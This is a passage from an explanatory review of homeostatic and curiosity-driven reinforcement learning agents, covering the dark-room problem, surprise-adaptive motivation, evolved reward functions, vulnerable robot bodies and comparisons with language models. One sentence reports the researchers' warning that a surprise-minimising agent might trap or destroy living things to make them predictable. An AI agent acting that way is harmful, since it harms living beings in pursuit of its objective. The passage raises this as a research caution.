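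Thornton worries that the principle then becomes true by definition, because a suitable set of expectations can make almost any behaviour unsurprising. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of a textbook on the theory, accepts that what an organism minimises has to be assessed case by case. This leaves engineers with the original problem, because a robot hasn't inherited expectations through evolution. Someone has to give it the expectation that its battery won't run out, and that expectation is a set point. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, likewise interpret the built-in preferences of such models as set points.

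Another reply is that the dark room is a poor choice in the long run. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent has to learn about the world now to avoid surprises later. When the theory covers future events, the quantity the agent minimises includes a term that rewards gaining information. Sun and Firestone had objected that people also ride rollercoasters and read poetry, which seem to have no benefit even in the long run. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain these activities in detail, but they regard the theory as a framework for producing testable models.

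Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, simulated the dark-room problem with an empty room and a busy one, where particles move until the agent tags them. The agent sees only a small area around itself. When the surprise-minimising agent treated that view as the whole state, it often hid in the empty room.

One remedy is to reward the agent for keeping its beliefs about the whole world stable, including the parts it can't see. A particle moving in the next room makes those beliefs uncertain, so the agent can't keep them stable by hiding from it. An agent trained this way found the particles and stopped them, while one rewarded only for gaining information found them and watched them move.

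But the particles can't make an agent uncertain until it discovers that they exist. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a separate exploration policy to go where the world model predicted badly, and used its experience to improve the model. The agent still needed a reward for exploring to escape the dark room. The researchers also warn that such an agent might trap or destroy living things to make them predictable.

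Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent choose between seeking and avoiding surprise. In a maze where nothing else moved, a surprise-minimising agent stood still, while a surprise-maximising one explored and found the goal. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, the minimiser caught them and the maximiser avoided them. The adaptive agent picks one objective for each episode and learns which gives the higher score:

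$$f=\left|\frac{H-H_{\text{random}}}{H_{\text{random}}}\right|$$

$H$ is the entropy of the states the agent visited, and $H_{\text{random}}$ is the entropy for an agent that acts at random. If random behaviour gives an entropy of 10, minimising gives 9 and maximising gives 14, then minimising scores 0.1 and maximising scores 0.4, so the agent learns to maximise.

This worked in the maze, and in a large field the agent caught more than half of the butterflies. In a small field, where even random movement caught most of them, the agent settled on avoiding butterflies, which gave it control over its surroundings but didn't earn points. In the games Space Invaders and Seaquest, an agent trained on the score had about the same entropy as a random one, so the method was unlikely to discover good play.

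### Searching for a better reward

A designer could also leave the reward itself to evolution. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the best reward function as the one that makes a learning agent fittest:

$$r^*=\arg\max_r\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[F(h)\bigr]$$

Here $h$ is the history of an agent that learns from reward $r$ throughout its life, $F$ is the fitness of that history, and the average is over many lives in different environments. An outer search tries different reward functions, and agents learn policies from each one by ordinary reinforcement learning.

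They tested this in a 6 by 6 grid with boxes in two of its corners. A closed box contained food, and once the agent opened the box, the food escaped unless the agent ate it at the next step. Fitness was the number of meals. In one version, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half.

The best reward function gave the agent 0.5 or 0.3 when it had just eaten. When the agent was hungry, it received −0.05 on most steps but only −0.01 when a box was half open. This small difference led agents to play with the boxes before there was any food in them, so when food appeared, they had already learned to reach and open the boxes. The best reward function based on meals alone gave −0.01 on every hungry step, so it did not encourage this play.

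Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions and reported averages over 200 environments. If every candidate needed 200 lives of 10,000 steps, the search would take 108 billion steps, or 720 times the four-legged animal's training, for a learner that used only a table. That total leaves out their repeats with different learning rates and amounts of exploration. Training the four-legged animal once with each of 54,000 reward functions would take 8.1 trillion steps, or about 12,800 years of simulated time. Singh and colleagues weren't trying to be efficient, and a cleverer search would need fewer candidates, but it would still have to simulate a life to evaluate each one.

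The designers still chose the measure of fitness, and they let the reward depend on hunger and the state of the boxes but not on the agent's location. They picked the candidate values from experience with the task. They also tuned how quickly the boxes closed so that going back and forth between them would benefit the agent.

The main advantage of fitness is that the designer only needs it to evaluate an agent's life afterward, whereas a reward has to guide learning along the way. Some rewards led agents to keep both boxes open more often than the best reward did, but those agents didn't take the time to eat, so counting meals was enough to reject those rewards.

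### Bodies that can break

A designer could build a robot with real limits instead of inventing a viability zone. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Man and Damasio proposed machines that regulate themselves as living things do, with bodies based on soft robotics. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* calls a body vulnerable when a poor internal state makes recovery harder. For example, if heat weakens a robot's motors, the robot takes longer to reach the shade and gets hotter on the way.

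With a physical robot, the designer would have less to specify. The designer wouldn't have to write an equation for how charging affects the battery or decide at what temperature a motor burns out. But the robot can only regulate what its sensors measure, so the designer still has to choose the sensors. The designer also has to decide how much motor wear to accept for a fuller battery. A breakdown would reveal a bad choice, but the broken robot couldn't learn from it.

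Most of the vulnerable agents built so far are simulations, and their designers wrote the rules that weaken them. Examples include Laurencon's walkers, which tire, and Yoshida and Man's foragers, which can become immobilised. A homeostatic controller has run on a physical robot, but no homeostatic agent appears to have learned to protect its own body from real, lasting damage.

Sensing such damage may be the easier part. Lee and colleagues point out that aerospace engineers already monitor machines for metal fatigue, deformation and other faults. They propose a framework rather than a robot. In this framework, the designer separates internal variables from external ones, restricts how the external variables affect the internal ones, and computes the reward from the internal variables.

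Lee and colleagues define internal state by what it does rather than what it is made of, so that the framework can also apply to transport or financial models. This makes it more widely useful but gives up the advantage of a real body, where physics determines when a part such as a motor fails. In a financial model, the designer has to decide what counts as survival.

### A satisfied agent has little reason to learn

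Even with a perfect set of variables, an agent may learn very little from having to survive. Once the four-legged animal can find both foods on time, learning anything more about its arena hardly improves its reward. A robot with a charger beside it could collect nearly all the available reward by staying there.

The argument that long-term regulation requires curiosity applies here in principle, because what the agent learns now might prevent a shortage later. But discounting gives a distant shortage almost no weight.

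Animals explore even when they don't need anything. Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to reach new ones. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore so soon after birth that they can hardly have learned it as a way to get food. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built in the motive to explore, which suggests that a drive for food and water alone leaves out something important.

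According to Lee and colleagues, starved fruit flies tend to exploit particular patches of food, while well-fed flies explore more widely. They suggest that an artificial agent's internal state could control exploration in the same way, but leave how to build this into deep networks for future work.

The usual solution in reinforcement learning is a curiosity reward, which the agent gets for reaching new states or for making prediction errors. But the agent may become fixated on random noise, such as television static, because it can never learn to predict what comes next. Yoshida and colleagues regard curiosity and homeostatic rewards as complementary, with curiosity helping the agent find resources that meet its needs. Combining the two seems more promising than making exploration a need like hunger, an approach that did worse than an ordinary novelty bonus in Metoyer's puzzles.

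Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning with homeostatic regulation*, combined curiosity with a term that they call homeostatic. Before rescaling, their reward is

$$r_t=\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s_f\rVert-\alpha\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s_k\rVert$$

One network predicts the next state, $\hat s_f$, from the current state and action. A second network also receives the action that the agent will take in that next state, and predicts $\hat s_k$. Knowing this action helps only if the agent behaves in a familiar way there. With $\alpha=1$, the reward is the first network's error minus the second's, so errors of 1.0 and 0.2 give a reward of 0.8, while errors of 1.0 and 0.9 give only 0.1. Neither network could predict pure noise, so noise should produce little reward.

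The agent had to learn how its movements worked in three connected rooms. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 7, its predictions tended to improve, and at 7 its positions clustered near the doors, where movement was hardest to predict. Its lowest average error was 0.87. Random movement had a lower error, 0.67, but it had the advantage of starting each ten-step episode in a random place. When every episode started in the bottom room, random movement reached the top room only 145 times on average in 150,000 episodes, far less often than the curious agents at any setting.

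"Homeostatic" in this work means staying close to familiar behaviour. The experiment supports balancing novelty with familiarity, but the agent had no energy level and couldn't die, so the experiment doesn't test curiosity in an agent that also has to eat.

### How far homeostatic agents are from general ability

The most general AI agents acquired their abilities differently. They are built on large language models, which learn from human text and then usually from further examples and task rewards. The largest models that Gan and Isola modified in 2026 are probably much smaller than the leading ones, but they have about 230,000 times as many parameters as the four-legged animal and 7,300 times as many as Dulberg's agents. The ForageWorld agents, with 512 recurrent units, probably had a few million parameters at most.

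Their training experience differs just as much. The four-legged animal trained for 150 million steps, while a modern language model with billions of parameters commonly trains on trillions of words or parts of words. A step isn't equivalent to a word, but the text is far more varied than the animal's experience, and much of it records what people spent years finding out.

Language models also handle a much wider range of tasks than homeostatic agents. Before any adaptation, the models in Gröger, Wen and Brbić's 2026 study were right more than half the time on average across 17 tasks. The most versatile homeostatic agents can forage, avoid or fight enemies and, in Crafter, build shelters, but each learned its skills in a single kind of world.

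This comparison doesn't rule out general ability from a survival reward, because the systems differ in size and data as well as reward. No published homeostatic agent seems to have come near the scale of a language model. But a larger network would probably do little for the four-legged animal. Its arena contains two kinds of food and no other problems, so an animal that eats on time has already learned nearly everything it can from its reward. For agents to learn carpentry from a survival reward, the designer would have to build a world where they need carpentry to survive.
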